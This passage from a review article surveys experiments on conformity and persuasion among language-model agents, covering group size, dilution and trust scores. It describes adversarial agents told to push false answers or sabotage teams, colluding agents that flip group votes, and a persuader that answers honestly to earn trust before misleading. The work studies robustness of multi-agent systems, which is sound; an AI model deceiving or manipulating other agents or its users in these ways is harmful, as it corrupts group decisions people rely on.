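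The group label could matter more than a peer's vote. A unanimous majority from outside the target's group persuaded it 7.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for a majority with no labels. Group labels affect people in the same direction but much more strongly. In a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, conformity was 32% without group labels, 58% when the majority came from the person's own group and 8% when it came from outside.

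The results on AI peers appear to conflict. The models Bellina and colleagues tested were less influenced by "chatbots" than by unspecified participants, but the models in *LLMs Trust Their Own* followed a majority of AI assistants more often (17.4%) than a majority of humans (11.8%). In the second experiment, the target was told that it was an AI assistant, so the AI peers belonged to its own group. "Chatbot" may also suggest a less capable source than "AI assistant".

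### Do models yield less than people?

*LLMs Trust Their Own* reports an average conformity rate of 13.3% with seven opponents and no group labels, well below the 32% it cites from Asch's early work. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, reached 40.8%. The other eleven averaged about 11%, and none exceeded 16.9%. Like Bellina and colleagues, the researchers counted only questions that the target had answered correctly alone, so the low rates can't be explained by questions the models were already getting wrong.

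It is harder to explain why Bellina and colleagues' models yielded so much more, with some of them wrong nearly every time. Their tasks were visual and had only two options. They also measured the probability of the wrong letter, whereas *LLMs Trust Their Own* recorded only the most likely answer. If seven opponents raise the probability of the wrong letter to 40%, the first method records 40% and the second records no conformity. *LLMs Trust Their Own* also can't show a plateau or a power law, because it never varies the number of peers.

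In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, asking the models to reason before answering halved the average, to 6.7%, but extra thought doesn't always help. In the version of BenchForm where the other players had been reliable earlier, a request to re-evaluate the answer cut GPT-4o's conformity rate from 38% to 11% but raised Qwen2-72B's from 31% to 45%. Reasoning also didn't stop o4-mini from being swayed by a majority of adversaries, who gave reasons of their own.

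### Number and share rise together

None of these experiments can separate the effect of the number of persuaders from the effect of their share of the agent's peers. In the last section's formula, the shift in logits is s × k^t / (N − 1)^u, where t measures the effect of adding persuaders and u measures the dilution caused by adding peers. In Bellina and colleagues' main test, all of the peers are persuaders, so k equals N − 1 and the formula simplifies to s × k^(t − u). A rising curve means that t is larger than u, so the share can't be the only thing that matters. But an exponent of 0.5 could mean that t is 0.5 and there is no dilution (u is 0), or that t is 1 and u is 0.5.

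Ko and colleagues, by contrast, always give the target five peers, so dilution is constant and the curve provides no information about u. The same is true of BenchForm's majorities of three to six. In the debates, the larger side grows from two to eight against a single opponent, so its share of the debaters also rises, from 67% to 89%.

Combining the two kinds of experiment wouldn't solve this, even with the same model and questions, because the honest peers in Ko and colleagues' study not only reduce the adversaries' share of the group but also argue for the right answer.

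A target agent that yields to three adversaries among five peers may be responding to the number of adversaries or to the fact that they are a majority. The difference matters to anyone designing a larger panel, because with eleven peers the agent would start to yield at three adversaries in the first case and at six in the second.

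## Does a single persuader lose force when the group around it grows?

A single persuader often loses force as the group grows, but sometimes by far less than you would expect from its shrinking share of the discussion. One model gave in more often in the larger group.

There are two reasons to expect a lone persuader to weaken in a larger group. The added agents' messages compete with the persuader's, and may argue for the right answer or take up space in the prompt. The persuader's effort may also be divided, as in Latané's rule that each of several people facing the same persuader feels less pressure than one person would. Every agent can read the whole of a message posted to the group, but a persuader that speaks once per round must choose which of nine targets' doubts to answer, whereas it could answer a lone target's doubts every time.

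A single persuader might instead gain force as the group grows, because targets that accept the claim may repeat it to the others.

### One target or nine

*Believed but Not Said* provides the most direct test, comparing pairs with groups of ten that each include one adversary. Every agent's prompt contains the last five rounds of discussion, so a target reads about the same number of messages from the adversary in both group sizes. In a group of ten, the target also reads messages from eight other ordinary agents, which had no warning about the adversary and no instructions to check facts.

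The adversary is the target's only peer in a pair but makes up just 11% of its peers in a group. Even so, 39.3% of targets in groups ended up privately giving the false answer, compared with 45.6% of targets in pairs. If the adversary's effect had fallen in proportion to its share of peers, the figure for groups would have been about 5%. In the formula given earlier, these averages give a dilution exponent, u, of only about 0.02, which means almost no dilution.

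The averages combine models that responded in opposite ways. The table shows the percentage of targets that ended up with the false answer.

| Model | Alone with the adversary | In a group of ten |
|---|---|---|
| HY3-preview | 20.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 23.3% | 14.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 56.7% | 43.0% |
| Gemma-4 26B | 43.3% | 48.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 46.7% | 70.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.3% | 45.9% |

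Each figure for pairs comes from only 30 conversations, so a gap of five or ten points could easily be chance. Being in a larger group clearly made GPT-OSS-120B less susceptible, as its persuasion rate fell by 37 points (with an uncertainty interval of 15 to 57). It seems to have made Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite more susceptible, as that model's rate rose by 24 points. The overall gap was about as small among agents that had known the right answer beforehand (38.6% in pairs and 33.0% in groups), so ignorance of the facts doesn't explain the overall result.

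### Converts and silent dissenters

The adversary may have lost so little force because the agents it converted helped persuade others. In the groups with three adversaries, an agent that didn't yet hold the false answer had a 9% chance of adopting it in the next round if none of its ordinary peers had adopted it, and a 66% chance if five or more had.

Some of this rise may come from the plausibility of the false claim rather than from converts persuading others. On questions where the false claim is more plausible, many agents will convert and the rest will be close to converting, even if they ignore one another. To measure the converts' own effect, researchers would have to add or remove their messages while keeping the question the same.

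Converts also push the claim less than the adversary does. With three adversaries, agents that privately held the false answer endorsed it in only 34% of their messages. In a discussion about the birthplace of the painter Jan van de Cappelle, one agent privately gave the false answer, "Orchies", but in the chat only asked why so many others had come across Amsterdam. If converts endorse the claim equally often when there is one adversary, the three or four converts in an average group of ten would add about one endorsement per round to the adversary's own, which would double the support for the claim but leave it far from a majority.

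Agents that privately kept the true answer also often failed to defend it. They rejected the false answer in 62% of their messages and otherwise mostly hedged or ignored it. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility among witnesses to an emergency. If agents leave corrections to one another, each newcomer adds less opposition than the one before, and the persuader keeps more of its force. Having more targets could therefore help a persuader as well as hinder it. The 62% comes only from groups of ten, though, so it doesn't show whether agents speak up less in larger groups.

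### One stubborn agent among agents that compromise

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, analyse this mixture of dilution and repetition with a model of human opinion that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. An opinion is a number, such as the probability that an agent gives to the persuader's answer. In each round, every agent moves to a weighted average of its initial opinion, its current opinion and its peers' opinions:

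new opinion = γ × initial + (1 − γ) × [α × current + (1 − α) × peers' average]

Stubbornness, γ, is how strongly an agent holds on to its initial opinion, and α is how slowly it moves away from its current one. The peers' average can give some peers more weight than others. The persuader has a γ of 1, so it never moves. (It is the smallest possible committed minority, a set of agents that never change their opinion.)

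If the ordinary agents have no stubbornness, they all end up with the persuader's opinion whatever the size of the group, though larger groups take longer to get there. Each round pulls them towards the one opinion that never changes, and nothing pulls them back.

If they have some stubbornness, they settle somewhere between their initial opinion and the persuader's. The result depends on a combination of γ and α called ψ (psi), the weight that an agent's final opinion gives to its peers instead of to its own starting point:

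ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − α + γα)

Suppose all the ordinary agents start at 0, the persuader stays at 1, and each agent pays equal attention to its n = N − 1 peers. An ordinary agent's peers are then the persuader and n − 1 agents like itself. If these agents settle at x, then

x = ψ × [1/n + x(n − 1)/n], which gives x = ψ / (n − ψ(n − 1))

The table gives this final opinion for several values of ψ. The last column shows where a target in a group of ten would settle if the other ordinary agents never moved from 0 and so passed on none of the persuader's influence.

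| Weight given to peers (ψ) | Pair | Group of 10 | Group of 100 | Group of 10, others fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 8% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 92% | 50% | 11% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 11% |

Ordinary agents therefore dilute the persuader's influence but also pass it on, and the more open they are, the more this offsets the dilution. With a ψ of 0.9, the persuader moves a target in a group of ten five times as far as it would if the other agents did not move.

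The prediction changes if the persuader doesn't have to share attention equally with the other agents. If it keeps 30% of every agent's attention as the group grows, and ψ is 0.9, the ordinary agents settle at 73% in a group of any size. In a star network, the agents at the edge hear only from one central agent. If that agent is the persuader, they settle at ψ however many of them there are.

Abedini and colleagues conclude that adding ordinary agents makes all of these networks more robust. In the two cases just described, the ordinary agents don't become harder to persuade. Robustness increases only because they average opinions over the whole group, including the persuader, whose opinion counts for less as the group grows.

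### Testing the stubborn-agent model

The same researchers ran groups of four, six and eight language models, each with one persuader that defended a randomly chosen wrong answer for ten rounds. They measured how often the other agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one, using only questions that those agents all got right without a persuader. In groups of six, the rate was 65% with the persuader at the centre of a star network, 33% when everyone could talk to everyone, and 24% with the persuader at the edge of a star. Enlarging the group from four to eight generally lowered the rate, but a persuader at the centre kept much of its advantage.

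The researchers also directly changed how much attention the persuader received. They labelled each agent's messages with a trust score based on ten warm-up questions and told the other agents to rely on it. For Qwen3-235B, this cut the rate of successful persuasion from 22% to 3%. But when the persuader answered the warm-up questions honestly and began to mislead only afterwards, its high score raised the rate to 61%. The scores had these effects without any change in the number of agents, so adding agents may protect a group only if the new agents draw attention away from the persuader.

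With its parameters set from the earlier rounds, the model accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the agents' stated probabilities in the last three rounds, depending on the language model and the type of question. This was a fairly easy test, because opinions had usually settled by then.

The model fits less well when a pair is compared with a group of ten. In a pair, the target settles at ψ, so the pair results in *Believed but Not Said* give a rough estimate of ψ that can be used to predict the group results. The estimate is rough because the experiment counts converted agents, while the model describes degrees of belief. With equal attention, the model predicts 36% for GPT-OSS-120B in a group of ten, not far from the actual 46%. For the average across models, it predicts 9%, but the actual figure was 39%. To produce 39%, the adversary would need about 77% of each agent's attention.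 It might well get more than an equal share, because it asserts the same answer whenever the topic comes up, while the others chat, hedge and ask questions.

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite yielded more often in the group, which divided attention cannot explain. If agents simply divide their attention, a target in a group never moves further than it would in a pair, so the agents already persuaded can at most make up for the persuader's smaller share of attention. For yielding to increase, agents would have to respond disproportionately to larger numbers, as GPT-4o did when Ko and colleagues added a third and fourth adversary.

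### Experts and saboteurs

A lone persuader can also be right. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave one team member expert information and tested whether the team used it. In one task, agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. A team's error was the sum of how many places each item was from its correct rank. The teams had two, four or eight members running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini or a mixture of the two. The members talked for four rounds, then took a majority vote on their final answers.

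Larger teams fell further short of what the expert achieved alone. The correlation between team size and this shortfall was between 0.32 and 0.59 across three tasks, whether or not the team knew who the expert was. In teams of four that knew, everyone was prompted to start from the expert's ranking and avoid compromise. Their average error on the Moon task was still 25.4, compared with 14.8 for the expert alone.

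When all four members of a team had the expert information, the error was only 16.2, so discussion itself wasn't the problem, at least in teams of that size. In the transcripts, non-experts often treated the expert's view as one opinion to balance against others. In one discussion, the expert explained why a portable heater was of little use on the sunlit side of the Moon, and another agent proposed moving it up to eighth place as a compromise. On two of the three tasks, teams that compromised more had larger shortfalls.

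The experts also compromised, unlike the stubborn persuader in the opinion model. On the same two tasks, teams did worse when their experts compromised more often. If both sides move towards the middle, each additional non-expert dilutes the expert's message and also pulls the expert further from the right answer.

The vote may also explain part of the effect of team size. An expert has half the votes in a team of two and an eighth in a team of eight, so the team's answer can move away from the expert's even if each member is just as easy to persuade.

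Pappu and colleagues also replaced the expert with a saboteur, which received the worst possible ranking and instructions to make the team do badly. The team's error hardly rose, whatever the team's size. The researchers suggest that the tendency to average opinions, which weakens the expert's influence, also protects the team from the saboteur.

This is plausible, but they ran each condition only three times. The worst possible ranking is also easy to distrust, because it puts the items most needed for survival at the bottom, whereas the adversaries in *Believed but Not Said* had plausible false answers, such as the wrong author for a novel. The saboteur also had little effect even in small teams, so there was hardly any influence for a larger team to dilute.

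### A lone persuader in five networks

In a social network, an agent hears from only some of the other members, so adding members doesn't necessarily give it more to read. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* tests persuasion in five networks modeled on who followed whom on Twitter, with 4,400 runs across four models and 55 policy statements. Half of the runs have one persuader, placed at the most-followed account, and the other half add a rival that argues the opposite.

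| Agents in the network | Possible follow links that exist | Average number of accounts each agent follows |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 22% | 3.7 |
| 24 | 10% | 2.4 |
| 30 | 65% | 18.8 |
| 36 | 14% | 4.8 |
| 42 | 26% | 10.5 |

The lone persuader did worst in the 30-agent network, which was the densest. Depending on the model, 22% to 52% of targets there moved towards the persuader by at least 0.10, compared with 69% to 83% in the other four networks. The gap was largest for GPT-4o (22% against 74%) and smallest for Gemini-2.5-Pro (52% against 69%).

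When a rival persuader was present, the pattern reversed. In the densest network, 49% to 68% of targets moved towards the original persuader, compared with 37% to 55% in the other networks. The researchers suggest that chatter in a dense network drowns out a lone persuader, but that when two compete, dense connections reinforce whichever side takes the lead.

The chatter explanation fits how the simulation works. An agent sees at most ten main posts per round, with some replies, so when it follows more accounts, more posts compete with the persuader's for those ten places.

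The targets' starting opinions could also explain much of the lone persuader's poor result. The simulation gives a target more initial support for the policy the closer it is to the persuader in the network. In the dense network almost everyone is close, so nearly all targets start out somewhat or strongly in favour, and a target that starts at 0.9 can barely rise by another 0.10. When there is a rival, starting opinions centre on 0.5 and this limit mostly disappears. The limit doesn't explain why the dense network overtook the others once a rival was present.

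These runs provide little evidence about the effect of the number of agents in a network. The densest network is the middle one in size, and the comparison averages the two smaller and two larger networks together. The five networks also differ in size, density and starting opinions, so comparing them can't separate the effects of each. But if the group is defined as the accounts a target follows, the dense network has by far the largest groups, and the lone persuader's weakness there is consistent with dilution.

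The evidence that targets strengthened the lone persuader by passing on its message is weak. In runs without a rival, seeing another agent relay the persuader's position had almost no measurable association with a target's next change of opinion. In runs with a rival, relays of the rival's position had a small but consistent association with targets moving towards that position.

### Why the results differ

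The results probably differ partly because the added agents behave differently. In Abedini and colleagues' experiments, every ordinary agent gives an answer and its reasons in each round, and these agents answer the questions correctly when there is no persuader. Each added agent therefore contributes a clear argument for the right answer. In the chats in *Believed but Not Said*, added agents don't have to give an answer, and many that know the truth don't defend it. Adding agents should therefore dilute the persuader's influence more in Abedini and colleagues' experiments, which matches what the two experiments found.

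The format and the models can matter more than the number of persuaders. In *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents debated in a structured format, mostly using GPT-4o. Even when three of the five agents colluded on a wrong answer, only 3.3% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. A single adversary in the free-form chats, which used other models, converted more than ten times that proportion.

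Results also depend on whether a study measures the group's final answer or each member's own answer. The colluding agents in *MADBench* changed the final answer from right to wrong on 28% of the tasks that the group otherwise got right, although they persuaded almost nobody. Conversely, the saboteur in Pappu and colleagues' study could have persuaded one or two members without changing the vote. The team errors in Pappu and colleagues' study therefore can't be compared directly with the private answers in *Believed but Not Said*.

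None of these experiments controls what the newcomers say. Researchers could write the newcomers' messages in advance, so that they oppose the persuader in some groups, repeat its claim in others, and discuss something unrelated in the rest. Running each version at several group sizes would show how much of the change in the persuader's influence comes from opposition, how much from repetition, and how much from having more to read.

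## If the proportion of persuaders stays the same, does a larger meeting persuade more?

A larger meeting often persuades an agent more even when the proportion of persuaders stays the same, but the persuaders' influence grows much more slowly than their number. If only the proportion mattered, an agent would react to six persuaders and three allies exactly as it would to two persuaders and one ally. Several small models shift further when they face the larger group, while others hardly respond to the difference.

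### The same contacts in larger meetings

The main experiment in *Same Contacts, Different Rooms* enlarges meetings without changing how often each pair of agents meets. Six agents, all copies of one small open model, take sides on a debate motion, such as abolishing capital punishment or subsidising space exploration. Each has a human-written argument for its side. In a meeting, every agent reads the arguments of the others present and then supports or opposes the motion. The researchers calculate the probability of support from the model's scores for the two options.

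The agents start every meeting from their original stances, with nothing carried over from earlier meetings. The results therefore show how agents respond after reading the others' arguments once, not where they would end up after a long discussion.

The basic timetable has 40 meetings of three agents. In 20 of them, each of the ten possible trios among the first five agents meets twice. The researchers replaced those 20 meetings with six meetings of all five agents. In these meetings, each pair still meets six times and each agent reads 24 arguments, but four at a time instead of two.

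Merging also keeps the average balance of opinion the same. Suppose one of the five agents opposes the motion, and of the other four, three support it and one opposes it. This agent attends six different trios. Three contain two supporters, and the other three contain one supporter and the other opponent. Supporters therefore supply 75% of the arguments it reads across the trios, the same as in a meeting of all five. But it reads at most two supporters at once in a trio, compared with three in the full meeting.

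For comparison, the researchers kept those 20 meetings the same and reshuffled the other 20 into different trios, again without changing how often any pair met. They ran all three timetables on six models and 14 motions, with 1,920 combinations of agents and starting stances for each motion. The table shows changes in the group's average support, in percentage points. The first two columns are root-mean-square changes (the square root of the average squared change), so rises and falls don't cancel out.

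| Model | Change from merging trios | Change from reshuffling trios | Shift toward the initial majority from merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite4.2-3B | 5.61 | 4.38 | 2.85 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 3.09 | 2.30 | 0.93 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 6.70 | 3.87 | 2.27 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 5.33 | 2.39 | 2.74 |
| Phi4-mini | 3.22 | 1.39 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.23 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| Average | 4.36 | 2.59 | 1.72 |

Merging had a larger effect than reshuffling in 81 of the 84 combinations of model and motion. It consistently moved support toward the side that most of the five had started on. Reshuffling raised support in some cases and lowered it in others, and its average shift toward the majority was at most 0.03 points in any model.

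The pull toward the majority was stronger when the majority supported the motion. When three or four of the five agents started in favour, merging raised support in all six models. When only one or two did, merging lowered support in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and split. Some models seem to lean toward "support" in larger meetings, whichever side has the majority. This lean doesn't inflate the 1.72 points, because supporters were the majority in exactly half of the starting patterns, so a constant lean cancels out.

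The analysis is exploratory, since it reuses measurements from a larger project. But when it was repeated, merging also had the larger effect in 35 of 36 combinations on six further motions, and in all 30 combinations with five other models.

The shift of 1.72 points understates the effect of meeting in fives. After the merger, only 6 of the 16 meetings that each of the five agents attends have five members, and the sixth agent attends none of these, so five-member meetings make up only about 31% (5/6 × 6/16) of the group's average. A companion test left out the sixth agent and compared three meetings of all five with one meeting of each trio. The root-mean-square difference was between 7 and 21 points, depending on the model, or about 3.2 times the figures in the table. If the shift toward the majority scales in the same way, it would be about 5.5 points.

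The averages also don't show which agents moved. Support can shift toward the majority because the minority yields, or because majority members read more arguments from their own side and become more certain. Only the first is persuasion in the sense of moving a target away from its starting position.

### How averaging can make a larger meeting look more persuasive

A larger meeting can shift the average even if the agents respond only to the share of persuaders, because the relation between logits and probabilities is curved.

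Suppose a target alone has a 27% chance of giving the persuaders' answer, which is a logit of −1. Its logit rises by 5 when all its peers are persuaders, falls by 5 when all are allies, and changes in proportion when they are mixed. The target attends two small meetings. In the first, it meets two persuaders, and its logit rises to 4, or 98%. In the second, it meets one persuader and one ally, whose effects cancel out, so its chance stays at 27%. Its average chance across the two meetings is 63%.

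If the same four peers, three of them persuaders, meet in one room, the target's logit rises by 2.5 to 1.5, a probability of 82%. The larger meeting appears 19 points more persuasive, although the target follows the same rule. The first small meeting took the target so close to 100% that much of the rise in the target's logit had no visible effect on the probability.

The larger meeting can also persuade less than the two small ones do on average. If the target starts at a logit of −4, or 2%, the two small meetings leave it at 73% and 2%, an average of 37%. The larger meeting takes it only to a logit of −1.5, or 18%. Merging the meetings tends to push the result away from 50%, upward if the average logit is positive and downward if it is negative.

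Reshuffling trios shows this effect in real models. If each peer has a fixed influence in a trio, reshuffling can't change an agent's average logit, because the agent still meets every peer equally often. It can only change which influences occur together. A rule with fixed influences accounted for 76% of the effect of reshuffling in LFM2.5-1.2B, 62% in Granite4.2-3B and 30% in Gemma4-E2B (measured by the squared size of the changes). It did not help explain the effect in the other three models.

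Averaging explains much less of the shift toward the majority. The researchers calculated what would happen if agents responded only to their peers' average influence, as in the example. Merging trios would then move support toward the majority by 0.16 points on average, less than a tenth of the actual 1.72. The rule did best for LFM2.5-1.2B, where it predicted a shift of 0.50 points and the actual shift was 0.93. In most of these models, then, larger meetings seem to have an influence beyond averaging.

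### What each added opponent contributes

In a separate experiment, the same researchers added opponents one at a time. A target with a fixed stance read arguments from up to six opponents and up to three allies, on 64 test items drawn from 19 motions. The table shows how far, in logits, opponents moved the target when there were no allies. It includes five models that were not in the main experiment.

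| Model | 1 opponent | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Size exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite4.2-3B | 4.6 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 12.4 | 0.56 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 1.7 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 0.87 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 3.8 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 0.41 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.54 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 | none |
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.77 (uncertain) |
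| Phi4-mini | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.97 (uncertain) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.27 |
| Nemotron3-Nano-4B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.24 |
| Ministral3-3B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | none |

Ten of the eleven models moved further with six opponents than with one. Seven have exponents that the researchers could estimate reasonably well, and these run from 0.10 to 0.87, so most show the diminishing returns that social impact theory requires. (For Gemma4-E2B, the uncertainty interval reaches 1.09, so its returns may not diminish at all.)

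The shift grows differently across models as opponents are added. In Qwen3.5-4B, the first opponent produces nearly all of the shift, and five more add only 0.2 logits. In MiniCPM5-2B and Gemma4-E4B, a single opponent has almost no effect, but the shift grows as others join, much as it did among Asch's students. A power law describes such a slow start poorly, which may be why the fit fails for one of these two models and gives an implausible exponent for the other.

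To predict the main experiment, the researchers also estimated how much influence each peer has in a larger meeting, compared with when it is alone with the target. They did this for the six models in the main experiment, using meetings with opponents, allies or both. In a meeting of three, each of the two peers has 50% to 77% of the influence it has alone with the target. In a meeting of five, each of the four peers has 29% to 49%. Four peers together therefore have 1.16 to 1.28 times the influence of two.

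That ratio would be 2 if influence were proportional to the number of persuaders and 1 if it depended only on their share. The models are much closer to the second case, with exponents of 0.21 to 0.36, but a larger meeting still has somewhat more influence than a smaller one with the same proportions.

These weights predicted the pull toward the majority well in Granite4.2-3B (2.26 of the 2.85 points) and slightly overestimated it in LFM2.5-1.2B. Averaged over all six models, they predicted 0.65 of the 1.72 points. They failed for MiniCPM5-2B, predicting a shift of −0.09 points when the actual shift was 2.74. This is probably because the prediction starts from the effect of each peer alone. MiniCPM5-2B barely responds to a single opponent but does respond to several, so no weighting of its responses to single peers can predict its response in a meeting of five.

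### Neutral statements and a fixed two-to-one ratio

Most experiments that add persuaders can't show whether later ones matter less because they are redundant or because each competes with more text. *Same Contacts, Different Rooms* helps separate these explanations with a control condition that adds three neutral statements to a room with one opponent and measures how much the opponent's influence changes. The neutral statements don't argue for the target's side, so any loss of influence comes from dilution, not counterarguments.

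They also increased the number of speakers while keeping the proportion of opponents fixed. The target first read arguments from two opponents and one ally, then from six opponents and three allies. The table shows the changes in logits, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Change in one opponent's influence with three neutral statements | Change from 2 opponents and 1 ally to 6 opponents and 3 allies |
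|---|---|---|
| Granite4.2-3B | −2.21 (−2.80 to −1.64) | 2.46 (1.56 to 3.42) |
| Gemma4-E2B | 0.34 (0.07 to 0.57) | 0.75 (0.07 to 1.47) |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −2.40 (−3.04 to −1.87) | 0.71 (0.49 to 0.94) |
| SmolLM3-3B | −0.34 (−0.49 to −0.19) | 0.08 (−0.21 to 0.44) |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 0.25 (−0.22 to 0.75) | 0.43 (−0.01 to 0.86) |
| Gemma4-E4B | −0.44 (−1.12 to 0.21) | 0.25 (−0.62 to 1.04) |
| Phi4-mini | 0.10 (−0.15 to 0.36) | 0.71 (0.46 to 0.99) |
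| Qwen3.5-4B | −0.68 (−0.87 to −0.46) | 0.24 (0.04 to 0.44) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.22) |
| Nemotron3-Nano-4B | −0.41 (−0.56 to −0.26) | 0.10 (−0.18 to 0.40) |
| Ministral3-3B | 0.15 (−0.02 to 0.30) | −0.32 (−0.49 to −0.13) |

Neutral statements clearly weakened the opponent in six of the eleven models. The opponent lost about half its influence in Granite4.2-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and Nemotron3-Nano-4B, and over 60% in LFM2.5-1.2B. In Gemma4-E2B, its influence rose slightly.

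With this control and the opponent counts, we can roughly separate the effect of adding persuaders (t) from dilution (u) in the earlier formula, s × k^t / (N − 1)^u. In the opponent counts, every peer is an opponent, so k equals N − 1 and the fitted exponents are t − u. If each neutral statement counts as one more peer, the control raises the number of peers from one to four and divides the opponent's influence by 4^u.

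For Granite4.2-3B, the influence falls from 4.6 to 2.4 logits, so u is about 0.5. Its fitted exponent is 0.56, which makes t about 1. The same calculation for LFM2.5-1.2B gives a u of about 0.7 and a t of about 1.1. In these two models, each opponent would add about as much influence as the one before if its argument didn't compete with the others. For Qwen3.5-2B, u is only about 0.1 and t is about 0.35, so later opponents seem to add less influence even without that competition. All these values are approximate, because a neutral statement may distract a model less than an argument does.

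Tripling both sides at a ratio of two to one clearly moved the target further toward the opponents in five models and clearly moved it back in one, Ministral3-3B. The intervals for the other five include or touch zero. The size of the shift also varies widely. Granite4.2-3B's would take a target from an even split to 92%, and Qwen3.5-4B's would take it to only 56%.

If the target counts as one of its own allies, though, the opponents' share of the room rises from 50% to 60% in this test, which could explain some of the extra influence. No design avoids the problem entirely, because keeping the opponents at half of the room would take five opponents and four allies, and the opponents' share of the peers would fall from 67% to 56%. Running both versions would at least show whether the target moves further under either definition of share.

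The merged meetings have the same problem. In the earlier example, if the target is counted, supporters make up half of each trio on average and 60% of the meeting of five.

The extra influence could also come from the arguments themselves rather than from social pressure. Each agent brings a different argument, so six against three can be better evidence than two against one.

*Same Contacts, Different Rooms* also cites *How does Adversarial Influence Scale in Multi-Agent Systems?* (Wu, Cekinmez and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that the share of adversaries, not their number, predicts defection in deliberation.

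### Groups of 10 to 40 at an 80/20 split

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* checks the effect of group size using larger groups and agents that talk to each other. GPT-4o mini plays every member in 30 scenarios, each about a policy that someone influential or a few peers have endorsed. In one, a homeowners' association considers phasing out petrol leaf blowers. At every group size, 80% of the agents privately oppose the policy and 20% privately support it. The conformity rate is the share of private opponents whose public statements are neutral or supportive.

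This rate was 64.7% in groups of 10, 60.0% in groups of 20, 55.3% in groups of 30 and 61.2% in groups of 40. There is no trend. With only 30 scenarios, differences of this size could easily be chance, and a real change of a few points could go unnoticed. De Marzo and colleagues tested three models in populations of up to 500 and found that the majority's influence at a given split stayed about the same or rose slightly as the population grew.

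The flat result is weaker evidence for the share hypothesis than it appears, because the prompts give the private opponents other reasons to conform. Each prompt describes signs that most people favour the policy and sets the goal "Share your thoughts while fitting in." Neither depends on how many agents are present. When the researchers removed both in groups of 20, GPT-4o mini's conformity rate across the full set of 100 scenarios fell from 64% to 53%. They therefore don't explain all of the conformity, but the researchers tested the effect of group size only with prompts that included both.

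The share of support that an agent encounters in the discussion also differs from the fixed 20%, because the agent sees the others' statements and not the private beliefs that the researchers held constant. If about 60% of the agents who privately oppose the policy make neutral or supportive statements, and all the supporters speak in favour, only about a third of the statements openly criticise it.

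Agents in the larger groups may not have read more messages, either. In the main experiment, eight of the 20 agents, chosen at random, spoke in each of two rounds. The paper doesn't report whether the number of speakers grew in the size check. If it stayed at eight, an agent in a group of 40 would have read about as many statements as one in a group of 10, and most of the larger group would not have spoken.

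The conformity rate measures what agents say in public, so it also can't show that anyone changed their mind. In the 20-agent groups, the researchers afterwards privately asked the GPT-4o mini agents that opposed the policy what proportion of the group opposed it. Their average estimate was 66%, and only 15% of them estimated less than half. Most of these agents seem to have gone along in public without concluding that they were outnumbered.

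The size check also included a single dissenter, who told the group it had serious concerns and asked whether anyone else did. The researchers counted a cascade when open opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points. This happened in two of the 30 scenarios with 10 agents, one with 20, two with 30 and one with 40. Cascades were so rare at every size that the test could hardly have detected a drop in a lone dissenter's influence as the group grew.

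## Does the pull of the majority weaken in populations of hundreds of agents?

The pull of the majority weakens in populations of hundreds for most of the 2023 and 2024 models that researchers have tested. The same 60–40 split sways an agent less in a group of several hundred than in a group of ten. Most of the newer models tested so far show no such decline. Some evidence suggests that the older models were overlooking the majority in a long list of opinions rather than resisting it.

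### Ten models and two letters

In *Large Language Model agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested groups of up to 1,000 agents. *Science Advances* published a revised version in August 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. The study used ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, and every agent in a group ran on the same model.

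Each agent's opinion is a letter, k or z, and half the agents start with each. Agents take turns at random. The agent whose turn it is sees a list of "all your friends", which gives each of the other agents a random name, such as X7v, and shows the letter it currently supports. The agent replies with the letter it wants to support, and this becomes its new opinion. The prompt doesn't include the agent's own current opinion or any earlier rounds, and it contains no instruction to agree.

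The researchers used meaningless letters because models prefer some words to others. The models strongly preferred "yes" to "no", for example. They had only a slight preference between k and z, which the researchers cancelled out by randomly swapping the labels during the simulation.

In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 runs. Llama 3 70B did so in some runs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

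### One number for the pull of the majority

The agents' choices roughly follow the rule introduced earlier for opinions with content, but without the term for an agent's own leaning. As before, m is the first opinion's lead as a proportion of the group, so an even split gives 0 and unanimity gives 1 or −1. De Marzo and colleagues write the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion as

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

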